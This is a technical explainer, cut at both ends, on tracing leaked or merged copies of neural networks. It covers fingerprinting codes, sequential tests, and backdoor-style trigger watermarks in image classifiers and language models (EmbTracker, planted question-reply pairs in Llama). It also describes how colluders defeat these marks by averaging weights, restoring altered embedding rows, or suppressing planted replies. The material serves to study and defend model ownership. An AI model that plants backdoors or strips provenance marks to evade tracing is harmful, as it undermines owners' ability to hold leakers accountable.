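| Total | | | +7.33 | +4.83 | −1.00 |

The answer to trigger 6 violates the marking assumption, since neither colluder's copy gives "overlap". This lowers each colluder's score by a third of a point, which is small compared with their gains on other triggers. Customer 52 matches once and gains little, because half of all customers have the matching label.

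The method uses what Simone and Škorić call a simple decoder, which scores each customer separately. A joint decoder scores whole groups and can extract more information from the same answers, but 100 customers form about 1.2 billion groups of six, so checking every group soon becomes impractical.

### Choosing the concentration

The best value of κ depends on how the colluders produce their answers. Simone and Škorić give a formula for the average rise in the colluders' combined score. If *b* of the *c* colluders have the label that the pirated model gives, the rise is a positive quantity multiplied by ½ − κ + (*b*/*c*)(*q*κ − 1). At κ = 1/*q*, the last term is zero, leaving ½ − 1/*q*, which is 0.4 for ten labels. The colluders' combined score therefore rises on average whatever strategy they use, as long as the marking assumption holds.

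At κ = 100, the multiplier becomes 999*b*/*c* − 99.5, which is negative when fewer than about one colluder in ten has the winning label. Colluders could exploit this by always giving their rarest label, a strategy called minority voting, but only in a group of more than ten. With six colluders and labels at a probability of 0.1, even a label that only one of them has adds 3 to that colluder's score and subtracts 0.33 from each of the other five, so the group's total score rises by 1.33.

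A high concentration should therefore be safe against the six colluders that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González planned for, and in their experiments κ = 100 identified traitors with fewer queries than κ = 0.1. Their explanation is that averaging weights acts much like majority voting, in which the merged copy gives the label that most of the colluders' copies have. Simone and Škorić proved that with three or more labels and κ near 1/*q*, majority voting keeps the colluders' combined score lowest. So averaging, the easiest attack on a network, may also be close to the best attack on a code with the standard κ. Raising κ makes majority voting less effective, but the firm gives up the guarantee against large groups that can choose their answers deliberately.

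### Why length grows with the square of the number of colluders

Let μ be the average rise in the colluders' combined score per trigger. After *m* triggers, the combined score is about μ*m*, an average of μ*m*/*c* for each of the *c* colluders, and at least one colluder must score at least the average. Innocent customers' scores spread out in proportion to √*m*. If those scores follow a normal distribution, a false accusation rate of 10⁻⁶ puts the threshold at about 4.75√*m*. The average colluder reaches it when μ*m*/*c* = 4.75√*m*, or *m* = (4.75*c*/μ)². Doubling the number of colluders halves their average score, and because the threshold grows with √*m*, reaching it then takes four times as many triggers.

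Simone and Škorić give the length for large groups as

*m* = (2/μ²) × *c*₀² × ln(1/(ε√(2π))),

where ε is the false accusation rate for each innocent customer. With two labels, μ is about 0.64 and the constant 2/μ² is π²/2, or 4.9. With ten labels and the best choice of κ, μ is about 1.4 and the constant is close to 1. For six colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 2,290 triggers with two labels and 474 with ten. Twelve colluders would need about 1,900 triggers even with ten labels, nearly twice the 1,000 that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González planted. The formula assumes that the marking assumption always holds and that the firm accepts a miss rate of about one half, so a real network would need more.

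Tardos's original formula, which had a constant of 100, would have required 50,400 triggers for the same six colluders. Simone and Škorić trace the excess to two design choices. Tardos tied the miss rate to the false accusation rate, which in this example would limit misses to one in a billion. He also scored only the positions where the pirates gave one of the two symbols, which ignored half the evidence. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) describes how the constant for two-label codes fell from 100 to π²/2. Tardos proved, however, that no code can avoid the growth with *c*².

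A larger set of labels also helps when the provider can accuse customers while the piracy is still going on. For this case, *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen, 2012) builds codes with many labels out of two-label codes. The length falls by a factor of half the number of labels, so a ten-label code is a fifth as long as a two-label one. The resulting constant, π²/10, is also close to 1. A firm whose classifier has only two outputs, such as "sound" and "defective", would need about five times as many triggers as the weld-inspection firm.

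### Stopping at a fixed false accusation limit

The code is long enough for the worst case the firm has planned for. If a single customer leaked the model, far fewer answers may be enough to identify them, and the pirate cannot learn triggers that the firm hasn't sent. The firm therefore sends triggers one at a time and checks the scores after each answer.

One rule accuses a customer as soon as the score passes a threshold *Z*, which depends only on the number of triggers sent so far and the false accusation limit. The threshold comes from Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random amounts. An innocent customer's score after *t* triggers is a sum of *t* amounts, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and none larger than 1/√τ. The inequality then limits the chance that the total exceeds *Z* to

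exp(−(*Z*²/2*t*) × 1/(1 + *Z*/(3*t*√τ))).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for *Z* gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution. With *L* = ln(1/ε) and *a* = 1/(3√τ), the threshold is

*Z* = *L* × (*a* + √(*a*² + 2*t*/*L*)).

The published formulas for this rule have sign problems that matter when implementing it. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's 2023 paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, and without it the bound would exceed 1 and limit nothing. Their 2024 paper, *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, includes the sign. Both that paper and BlackCATT, by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, give the threshold with a ± sign, but only the minus gives a positive value.

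For ε = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 0.038, the threshold is about 48 after one trigger, 56.5 after 19, 81 after 100 and 192 after 1,000. Over many triggers, the threshold rises roughly with √*t*, while a guilty customer's expected score rises in proportion to *t*, so the score should eventually exceed the threshold.

In the simplest case, all ten labels are equally likely, customer 37 leaked its copy alone, and the copy still gives the right answer to every trigger. Each match adds 3 to customer 37's score. After 18 triggers, the score is 54, below the threshold of 56.1. After 19, the score is 57, above the threshold of 56.5, so the firm accuses customer 37.

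If fine-tuning had spoiled 30% of the answers, customer 37's score would rise by 3 points on 70% of triggers and fall by a third of a point on the rest, an average gain of 2 points per trigger. The score would pass the threshold after about 31 triggers. Spoiled answers delay the accusation but don't prevent it, as long as the copy matches the customer's code clearly more often than the 10% expected by chance.

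Requiring 19 matches is very cautious. An innocent customer has a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of matching all 19, and six matches would already meet the limit of 10⁻⁶. Part of the excess comes from the cutoff, which allows for single scores as high as 1/√0.038, or 5.1, although no score in this example exceeds 3. With 3 as the maximum, 13 matches would be enough to accuse customer 37 under the same inequality. The rest comes from using a general bound instead of an exact calculation.

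Treating the scores as normally distributed would err the other way. A score of 57 after 19 triggers is 13 standard deviations above zero, and a normal distribution would put the chance of a score that high at around 10⁻³⁹, far below the true 10⁻¹⁹. Simone and Škorić found that the normal approximation becomes more accurate with longer codes and higher κ. It is not reliable for an investigation that ends after a couple of dozen queries.

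The fixed rule's error bound, which comes from Bernstein's inequality, applies to a single check at a chosen moment. A firm that checks after every trigger, up to 1,000 times, gives an innocent customer's score up to 1,000 chances to exceed the threshold. Dividing ε by 1,000 corrects for this and raises the requirement in the example from 19 matches to 29. The bound is so cautious for short runs that the uncorrected rule is probably safe in practice, but a firm that wants to state an error rate in court would do better to make the correction.

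The rule also cannot clear a service. If nobody's score passes the threshold, the firm can only send more triggers or give up.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that can end in either an accusation or a clearance. For each customer, the firm divides the probability of each score if the customer is a colluder by its probability if the customer is innocent. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total *W*. The firm accuses the customer if *W* rises above log((1 − ε₂)/ε₁), where ε₁ is the false accusation rate and ε₂ is the miss rate. If every customer's total is below log(ε₂/(1 − ε₁)), the firm clears the service. With ε₁ = 10⁻⁶, ε₂ = 10⁻³ and base-10 logarithms, the two bounds are about 6 and −3.

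In the same simple case, a leaker's copy matches each trigger with probability 1 and an innocent customer matches with probability 0.1. Each match multiplies the ratio by ten and adds 1 to *W*. The exact upper bound is 5.9996, so *W* passes it on the sixth match. The test therefore needs six queries, compared with 19 for the fixed threshold.

This version is too brittle to use because it assumes that a leaker's copy never gives a wrong answer. A single mismatch therefore makes the ratio zero and permanently clears customer 37. The firm has to allow for mismatches caused by damaged copies or collusion.

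Suppose the firm plans for six colluders and assumes that the merged copy answers each trigger with the label of one colluder picked at random. Each colluder then matches with probability 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/10, or 0.25. A match adds log₁₀(0.25/0.1), about 0.40, to a colluder's total, and a mismatch subtracts about 0.08. A lone leaker whose copy matches every time now needs 16 matches instead of six, because each match adds less. If there really are six colluders, each one's total rises by only about 0.04 per trigger on average, so reaching a total of 6 takes around 150 triggers.

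In this example, a wrong assumption about the colluders cannot raise an innocent customer's chance of being accused above 1 in 999,000. Whatever match probability *r* the firm assumes for a colluder, an innocent customer's ratio changes on each trigger by an average factor of 0.1 × (*r*/0.1) + 0.9 × ((1 − *r*)/0.9), which is always 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $999,000 is at most 1 in 999,000. Unlike the fixed rule's limit on false accusations, this limit holds however often the firm checks the ratio.

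With unequal labels, these probabilities are harder to calculate, because the scores of both innocent and guilty customers depend on which labels merged copies tend to give. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González estimated them by merging the copies of randomly chosen groups of six customers and recording the scores of customers inside and outside each group. The accuracy of error rates estimated this way depends on how realistic the simulation is.

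Clearing a service usually takes longer than catching a lone leaker. Under the six-colluder plan, an innocent customer's total falls by about 0.03 per trigger and takes about 95 triggers on average to reach −3. The firm has to wait until all 100 customers' totals are below that bound, and a few chance matches can keep one customer's total above it long after the others have fallen below. That helps explain why Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed more than 200 queries on average to clear an innocent model.

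A cleared service may still be running a leaked copy. In the example, a guilty customer's total tends to rise only if the pirated model matches that customer's codeword on more than about 17% of triggers. If pruning lowers the match rate below that, the test will tend to clear the service, even though the remaining matches may exceed the 10% expected by chance. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González acknowledge that the miss rate could exceed its nominal limit after such attacks, because they estimated the colluders' scores from copies without further attacks. They therefore also accuse customers who exceed the fixed threshold, and say this second rule is why their experiments had no misses.

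Theoretical work supports choosing Wald's test as the main rule. *Optimal sequential fingerprinting* (2015) analyses the case where the code is fixed in advance and accusations can come between rounds, which is how a firm uses a list of triggers. In that case, both Wald's test and a sequential version of Tardos's scheme are close to the best possible for large groups, and the paper generally favours Wald's. That preference depends on good estimates of the score distributions. A firm that trains its 100 copies once can get these estimates by merging some of the copies and measuring the scores before it ships any. In federated learning, the copies keep changing during training and the estimates might need repeating each time, so Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used only the fixed threshold in their 2024 study.

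## Training a distinguishable copy for each customer

The codebook is only a table of labels, so the firm still has to train customer 37's copy to reproduce that customer's row. It can do this with ordinary training by mixing the triggers in with the weld photographs and using the customer's codeword as the triggers' labels. The labels need not make sense, because a network with enough spare weights can memorise a trigger as an exception, just as it can memorise a mislabelled photograph.

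Security researchers call a planted response like this a backdoor. An attacker who tampers with someone else's training data can use the same method to make a model misbehave on a secret signal. Researchers have built tools to remove backdoors, and those tools could also remove the firm's marks.

### One hundred copies of a digit classifier

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They knew of no earlier black-box scheme that could trace colluders. Their network had three layers that detect local patterns and a final layer with one output per digit. They trained 100 copies, each for ten passes through the images. After every 1,600 images, they also trained the copy on all 1,000 triggers, using labels specific to that copy, so more than a third of its training examples were triggers.

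All 100 copies started from the same random weights. Tracing failed when the copies started from different weights, most likely because each network used different internal features to memorise the triggers. A firm using this method would therefore have to keep the starting weights and reuse them for every new customer.

With these copies, finding a lone leaker took 18 queries on average, instead of 600 with separate triggers. Clearing an innocent model took an average of 301 queries with the concentration κ at 0.1 and 226 with κ at 100. With the triggers and a further mark in the weights, accuracy was 97.46%, compared with 97.64% for an unmarked network. That is about two more errors per 1,000 digits, on a task that leaves even a small network plenty of spare capacity.

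To simulate collusion, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González chose 500 random groups of copies for each group size and averaged the weights within each group. In preliminary tests, picking each weight at random from one of the colluders' copies had a similar effect. They then fine-tuned some of the averaged copies for ten passes through digits they had held back, and pruned others by setting 80% of the weights in the pattern-detecting layers to zero. The table shows the violation rate, the share of triggers on which the resulting copy gave a label that none of the colluders' copies gave.

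| Copies averaged | No further attack | Fine-tuned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (no averaging) | 0% | 2.3% | 19% |
| Two | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Six | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29% |

Violation rates were similar with two colluders and with six, which suggests that more answers were scrambled in the larger groups. A larger group has more labels between them, so a random answer is more likely to match one and satisfy the marking assumption. If all ten labels are equally likely, a completely random answer violates the assumption 81% of the time with two colluders but only 53% of the time with six.

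Tracing a copy still works at even the worst of these rates, but it takes more queries. For a single pruned copy, with equally likely labels, a violation rate of 19% would raise the number of triggers needed to pass the fixed threshold from 19 to about 25.

### Noise, ordinary images or a blend

Most of these results come from triggers made of random noise. Noise doesn't resemble the main task's inputs, so the planted label doesn't conflict with a correct one. But a pirate can easily filter it out.

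Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also tried ordinary digits that they had left out of the main training. These are hard to spot, but they make a merged copy difficult to trace. Suppose customer 37's copy answers "2" to one picture of a seven and customer 38's answers "5". Both copies have also learned what a seven looks like from thousands of other pictures. When the two customers average their copies' weights, the conflicting exceptions can weaken each other while the shared knowledge remains, and the merged copy answers "7".

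Their compromise was a blend of 90% ordinary digit and 10% random noise, which looks like an ordinary digit to a person. They left the clean version of the digit in the main training data with its correct label, so the network had to learn to react to the faint noise. The blends needed a reasonable number of queries. They seem the best of the three options for the weld-inspection firm, although the experiments did not test whether noise this faint survives when a pirate's service compresses or resizes incoming photographs, which might erase it.

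### A companion mark in the weights

If the firm gains access to the suspect's weights because of the trigger answers, it can use a companion mark there to identify the remaining colluders. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González put this mark in the network's third layer. They use a secret table of random numbers to reduce the layer's 73,728 weights to 1,000 numbers, which allows 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, one for each customer. During training, the algorithm adds a penalty of exp(−*r*), where *r* measures how closely the direction of the layer's 1,000 numbers matches the customer's. The penalty is lowest at a perfect match, when *r* is 1, so training turns the layer towards the customer's direction while the network learns the digits.

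When six customers average their copies equally, *r* should still be about 0.41 for each of them. An unmarked network pointing in a random direction would typically score about 0.03 above or below zero, so the firm can identify all six. In the experiments, the scores were clear enough to accuse every colluder in groups of up to six, even after pruning. Pruning did the most damage, perhaps because the mark relies on weights that matter little for recognising digits.

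The mark alone lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is a small loss for a firm that already trains a separate copy for each customer.

### Confining the mark to 1% of the weights

Giving each customer separate triggers is the older approach. Li, Wang and Liew proposed it for federated learning, where each participant receives the shared model and could leak it. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González object that the design does not account for averaging, an easy way to produce an untraceable copy. Later designs have still used separate triggers and concentrated on reducing the work of marking each copy.

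*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TraMark. In each round of federated training, the server averages the participants' updates, which would also blend their watermarks. TraMark avoids this by reserving a small set of weights for the watermarks. Halfway through training, the server selects the 1% of weights closest to zero, assuming the model needs them least. From then on, it averages only the other 99% and trains each participant's 1% separately, for five steps per round, on 100 trigger images.

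Each participant's triggers are pictures of one handwritten digit. In a classifier for animals and vehicles, participant 3's copy might be trained to classify every handwritten 3 as a cat. To trace a leak, the server runs the suspect model on pictures of all the digits and identifies the participant whose digit gets its planted label most often.

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested four image datasets, each split among ten participants in two ways, and attributed 99.58% of the copies correctly (one error in 240). Model accuracy fell by an average of 0.54 percentage points. In a larger test with 100 participants and 1,000 image classes, they traced every copy. The marks were still readable after fine-tuning and moderate pruning. On the simplest dataset, a method designed to remove backdoors cut correct attributions from 97% to 70%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 73%.

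The rate of correct attributions from the marks fell to 84% with half as many weights and to 54% with half as many trigger images.

The test is much weaker than these figures suggest, because it cannot show that nobody is guilty. Every model, even one that a rival trained independently, scores highest on some digit, meaning that it gives that digit its planted label most often. Xu, Hu and colleagues put the false positive rate at one divided by the number of labels, and call it negligible for a model with 200 labels. But 1 in 200 is 5,000 times Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's limit of one in a million. The rate also covers only a single named suspect. If every label belongs to a participant and the server checks them all, it will always accuse someone. Requiring a minimum accuracy on the top-scoring digit would help, since marked copies are far more accurate on their own triggers than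 on other participants' triggers.

TraMark also needs a separate label for each customer, so the weld classifier's ten labels would cover only ten customers. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest adding outputs, and found that going from ten to 20 lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points. That may work in a federation of hospitals or banks, but a pirate who has the weld classifier's weights would notice 90 added outputs that match no defect and could delete them.

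### A mark beside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attach a small program to the network without changing the network itself. When a query comes with a customer's valid secret key, the program can replace the network's answer with its own. It combines the image and the key in a hash function, which turns any input into an apparently random number. It then converts that number into one of the labels. The same set of triggers therefore gives each customer a different codeword, and the firm can recalculate any codeword from the key instead of storing it.

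Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users with 100 triggers. Each copy always matched its own user's labels. It matched another user's labels about 10% of the time with ten classes, or 0.1% with 1,000. The highest match between a copy and the wrong user was 23 out of 100. Chance alone would produce about one match that high among 9,900 such pairs with ten equally likely labels, so the codewords behave like random ones.

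Because the mark isn't in the network, this design needs no extra training, doesn't reduce accuracy, and is immune to fine-tuning. But it also means that anyone who can open the package can delete the program and keep an unmarked classifier. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their applications strictly require black-box access. The scheme could suit a classifier sealed inside a factory camera, if a pirate can only copy the whole device. The firm must also be able to send the key through the suspect service to the program, which may not be possible if the service is a website that accepts only photographs.

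### Marking a language model through one word

A language model has a vocabulary instead of a short list of labels. It stores a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. Changing one row affects only text that contains that word or fragment.

*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to mark copies with almost no extra computation. The server picks a rare word and trains only that word's row until any prompt containing the word produces a fixed response, such as a set phrase at the end of the answer. For each customer, it then copies the trained row over a different word's row and restores the first word's original row, so each customer's copy reacts to a different word. The server derives that word from the customer's digital signature, which ties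 it to an identity.

Zhao and colleagues designed EmbTracker for federated training in which participants update only a small set of add-on weights and do not change the embedding table. The server trains the marked row once, however many participants there are, and reinforces the response with some shared training in each round. In tests on 11 text and image-question datasets, copies gave the planted response to their own trigger word between 95% and 100% of the time. Accuracy usually stayed within two points of an unmarked model's, and the largest drop was 3.4 points. When an attacker planted a second mark by the same method, the original still worked 98% of the time.

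To trace a leak, the firm has to try every customer's word, as with any scheme that uses separate triggers. A more serious problem is that a pirate could easily find the mark. Zhao and colleagues assume that customers do not collude and don't know about the marking. If customers 37 and 38 compared their otherwise identical embedding tables, they would find two rows that differ, and each could restore its own altered row from the other's copy. With a public base model such as Llama-2-7B, customer 37 could find and restore its altered row alone, by comparing its table with the one Meta published.

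### How many marks one language model can hold

Spreading many marks through the whole model makes them harder to remove by comparing files. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of secret questions and replies to find how many it could learn before it got worse at other tasks. With natural-sounding questions and random replies, performance dropped significantly after 256 pairs. The model gives certain words a high probability after an ordinary question, and training it to give a random reply instead disturbs its other knowledge.

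They solve this by choosing replies that are unusual but sensible. For each question, they rank the possible next words by probability, skip the top words that together account for 80% of it, and pick at random from the next three. The unmarked model would give the chosen reply only 1.4% of the time on average, so the reply still works as evidence. During fine-tuning, they also pull the weights back towards their original values and mix in text that the original model wrote.

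With these measures, Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model with eight billion weights, held 24,576 pairs without scoring significantly worse on standard tests. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, more than 60% of the pairs survived.

To trace customers, the firm draws up one list of pairs, each a prompt and a planted reply. It includes each pair in each customer's copy independently with a fixed probability, so it can add new customers without changing earlier copies. When a suspect model gives a planted reply, every customer whose copy contains that pair gains a point. The firm identifies the customer with the highest total as the source.

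Nasery and colleagues tested collusion among three hosts who ran their copies side by side and compared the replies before answering. The owner had made 2,048 copies. Each copy included each of 2,048 listed pairs with probability 0.243, so it contained about 500 pairs, and three copies would have about 29 in common. All three models give the planted reply on those 29, so comparing replies doesn't expose them. Even if the hosts refuse to answer whenever their models disagree, each still scores about 29 points, while an innocent customer scores about seven. Nasery and colleagues found nearly perfect detection at this size against several voting strategies.

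The number of pairs that guarantees detection of at least one of *K* colluders rises steeply with the size of the group. It grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × *K*ᴷ⁺¹, which is 648 for three colluders and about 18 million for six. Nasery and colleagues doubt that this will matter in practice, since running six models for every query costs six times as much. That argument holds for hosts who run their copies side by side, but hosts who average the copies' weights get a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

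A single host may also be able to suppress the planted replies without accomplices. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports an attack that suppressed all 16 planted replies of this type in a model while reducing its usefulness by less than 5%. The figure of 24,576 therefore measures how much a model can memorise, not how much would remain readable after an attack by a determined pirate.

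### Tracing an attack back to the copy it came from

Differences between copies can also help trace an attack when nobody has leaked anything. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Because all customers' copies learned the same task, an example made on one copy often fools the others. A welding contractor licensed as customer 37 could experiment on its own copy until it found a surface pattern that made a cracked weld pass as sound, then use the pattern on welds that customer 52 inspects. The firm might have only the altered weld as evidence.

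In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues prepare for this by adding a small second network, the tracer, to the classifier that all copies share. A copy's output is the classifier's output plus a small fraction of the tracer's. They train the tracer to react strongly to tiny changes in the image, so an attacker looking for the easiest way to change the copy's answer tends to exploit the tracer instead of the classifier. Each buyer's tracer has its outputs in a different order, so the altered image works best against the copy it was made on.

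To find the source, the seller runs the example through every tracer and measures how far each one favours the wrong label over the original. The tracer with the largest difference points to the buyer. With five copies of an image classifier, and the tracer contributing 15% of each copy's output, this method identified the right copy in 96% to 98% of cases, depending on the attack. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.30% to 94.07%. With ten copies, the method still identified the right one in more than 96% of cases.

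Reordering the outputs adds almost no overhead, but a ten-label classifier allows only 90 sufficiently different orders, too few for the weld-inspection firm's 100 customers. Fang and colleagues suggest also scrambling the tracers' inputs to get more combinations.

Collusion makes tracing harder. When an attacker made examples that fooled two copies at once, the tracing success rate fell from 98% to 50%, because the attack then relied more on the classifier that both copies shared. Training a slightly different classifier for each copy brought the rate back to 97.5%, but gave up the design's main saving, which was to train one classifier for all copies.

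In *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, an undergraduate project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) use the altered pixels in an adversarial example to identify the customers who made it. Each customer's copy ignores a different secret set of pixels. Changing an ignored pixel doesn't affect the copy's answer, so an attacker using that copy has little reason to change it much. If several customers combine their examples, the pixels that all their copies ignore should still show little change. The sets are chosen from a code so that every small group of customers leaves a different pattern. To reduce training, the copies differ only in their first few layers and share the rest.

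### Full copies or small add-ons

Training 100 networks from scratch, as Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González did, takes 100 times as much computation as training one. A firm with a larger model would do better to train it once and then fine-tune a codeword into each copy. This should also meet the need for common starting weights, since every copy begins from the same trained model.

Storage is a smaller problem. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 copies need 1.4 terabytes. The firm could delete each copy after delivery, because tracing requires only the triggers and the codebook. A codebook with 1,000 answers for each of 100 customers, where each answer is one of ten labels, fits in 50 kilobytes. But the firm would want to keep some copies to simulate collusion and estimate the scores.

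Serving the copies costs more if the firm runs them on its own machines. When all customers use the same weights, one server can process their queries together. With 100 sets of weights, each set needs its own memory, even when its customer sends no queries. Small add-ons avoid most of this expense. One EmbTracker row takes about eight kilobytes, so the rows for 100 customers would add less than a megabyte to a single shared model. But these marks help least when the model is hosted, since a customer who trains a surrogate on its answers is unlikely to copy the triggers.

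When the weights leave the firm, an add-on still saves training, but it also reveals where the mark is. Xu, Hu and colleagues concede that colluders could find TraMark's region by comparing their copies, because the other 99% of the weights are identical. Training a codeword into the whole network changes weights everywhere, so comparing copies doesn't show which ones carry the mark.

A firm might get some of both advantages from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning with add-on weights. LoRA represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. For a seven-billion-weight model, a modest set of these smaller tables takes up about eight megabytes. The firm could train and store one set per customer, then add their products into the main weights before delivery, leaving no separate part to remove. None of the designs above works this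 way, and colluders could still average their copies. A removable add-on is probably good enough for a classifier in a sealed device, where customers cannot compare weights.

The firm also has to test every copy before shipping it, and again with each new version of the classifier. Accuracy varied little among Xu, Hu and colleagues' ten copies of one image classifier, from 88.08% to 88.69%. But two weld classifiers with the same overall accuracy can miss different cracks, and a customer whose copy missed one would want to know whether the mark caused the error.

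## Keeping copies traceable when customers combine them

When customers 37 and 38 average their classifiers' weights, the resulting model usually inspects welds about as well as either original, whereas averaging two ordinary programs number by number would produce nonsense.

### Why averaging spares the main task but not the marks

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, use "mode connectivity" to explain why a mixture of customers' copies can still work well. Researchers have found that networks trained well on the same task tend to be connected through other sets of weights that also work well, so a mixture of two good networks is often good too. This is especially likely for marked copies, because they usually start from the same weights and learn the same task.

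A simplified network shows why the marks fare worse. Suppose each layer only multiplies its input by one weight. Customer 37's copy has weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ in its two layers, and customer 38's has *b*₁ and *b*₂. The merged copy multiplies its input by

(*a*₁ + *b*₁)/2 × (*a*₂ + *b*₂)/2 = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*a*₂)/4.

For ordinary welds, the two copies have learned nearly the same weights, so all four products are nearly equal and the average changes little. For a trigger, the weights differ, and only *a*₁*a*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂ come from the original copies. The other two products pair one customer's first layer with the other's second, and those layers were never trained together.

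Each additional layer doubles the number of products, but only two belong to the original copies, which is two of 16 in a four-layer digit classifier and two of 65,536 in a 16-layer network. Real networks are more complicated because they have nonlinear steps between layers, and a trigger's answer need not depend on differences in every layer. When merged copies give labels unrelated to either colluder's, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues attribute this to the greater nonlinearity of deep networks.

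Image generators lose their marks less erratically when copies are merged. In the methods that Fei and colleagues compared, every picture a customer's copy generates contains that customer's 48-bit codeword. They averaged pairs of copies and measured picture quality by FID, a distance from real photographs (lower is better). For three of the four earlier methods, the merged model scored within 0.3 points of a single copy's score of 24, but its pictures matched each colluder's codeword on only about 75% of the bits.

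The marking assumption predicts that a model merged from two customers' copies will keep the bits on which their codewords agree. Two random codewords agree on about half their bits, and the merged model matches each colluder on about half of the rest, so it matches each colluder on about 75% overall. An innocent customer matches 50% on average, so some evidence remains, but 48 bits are too few to identify colluders safely. An innocent codeword has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of matching at least 36 of the 48 bits (75%). Among 10,000 customers, three or four innocent ones would therefore match about as many bits as the colluders.

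Colluders can combine weights in other ways, for instance by taking each whole layer at random from one copy or the other. They could also average the copies unequally, but the merged copy would then be more similar to one colluder's copy and expose that customer.

### Federated learning as a testing ground

Most recent experiments on this problem use federated learning. Suppose 20 hospitals want to train an X-ray classifier but are not allowed to share their patients' images. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Some or all of the hospitals train their copies on their own images and send back the changed weights. The coordinator averages the changes, applies them and sends out the new model. This cycle repeats hundreds of times.

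Every hospital therefore holds a working model that it could sell. In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed that the coordinator put a different mark into the weights of each copy before sending it out. They considered leakers who fine-tune, compress or re-mark a copy, or use a backdoor-removal tool, but not leakers who average copies together.

This setting is harder than an ordinary sale. Each hospital trains a copy that already contains its own mark, so its update carries traces of that mark into everyone else's copy. The coordinator has no X-rays for checking or repairing the model. Each hospital also receives many unfinished versions, any of which it could leak.

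The weld-inspection firm has none of these problems because it trains on its own photographs, receives no updates from customers and ships only finished copies. But its customers can average copies in the same way, and like the coordinator, the firm can inspect every copy before delivery. A training method that makes merged copies traceable should therefore work for the firm too, though the failure rates for early leaks mostly don't apply to it.

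### Two repairs that worked on handwritten digits

In their 2024 paper, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained their digit classifier in a simulated federation of 100 data owners with 525 images each, using the same shared list of 1,000 triggers as before. An owner training alone reached about 86% accuracy on average, so the researchers wanted every copy to be traceable by the time the joint model passed that level.

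The copies learned their triggers perfectly, and the test always traced an unaltered copy from a single leaker. But when two owners colluded by averaging their copies, the test missed both of them in 497 of 500 trials, and it missed every group of six. A single leaker escaped in 84% of trials by fine-tuning the copy and in 72% by pruning it. The marks were just as vulnerable to averaging when each owner had separate triggers.

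This probably happened because very few neurons reacted to the triggers. Updates from other owners' copies kept disturbing the neurons that recognised digits, so the planted answers came to depend on a small group that contributed little to the main task. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore added dropout, which switches off a random 20% of neurons at each training step so that no answer can depend on just a few. With dropout, they caught at least one colluder in every trial, including trials where groups of six pruned the merged copy. The trials with those groups took 97 queries on average.

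Marking every copy in every training round takes a lot of computation, so they also tried marking less often as training went on. This still identified at least one colluder every time, but when groups of six pruned their combined model, the average number of queries needed rose to 140. The companion mark in the weights needed no repair and identified every colluder.

In a follow-up, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, tried to steer the marks into weights that a pirate cannot afford to change. Before each marking step, they shrank the less important weights so that training would rely on the others. One version treats large weights as important and multiplies each weight *w* by

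exp(*T*|*w*|)/exp(*T*|*w*|ₘₐₓ),

where |*w*|ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest weight in the layer and *T* sets the strength. With *T* = 2 and a largest weight of 0.5, the largest weight is unchanged and a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 45% of its value. The other version shrinks the weights that vary most from copy to copy, on the theory that weights on which all copies agree matter most to the main task.

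On the same small digit classifier, both versions generally reduced the number of queries needed with up to ten colluders, although the second did less well after fine-tuning. In February 2026, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues moved to deeper networks and photographs and found that neither dropout nor this kind of scaling made a significant difference.

### How BlackCATT trains for collusion

In a new method called BlackCATT, the coordinator holds every copy, so it can merge some of them itself during training and correct the result. The method therefore doesn't rely on marks happening to survive a merger.

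Each round begins with the owners' updates. The coordinator averages the changes that the participating owners made to their copies and adds this average to every marked copy:

θⱼ ← θⱼ + Δ,

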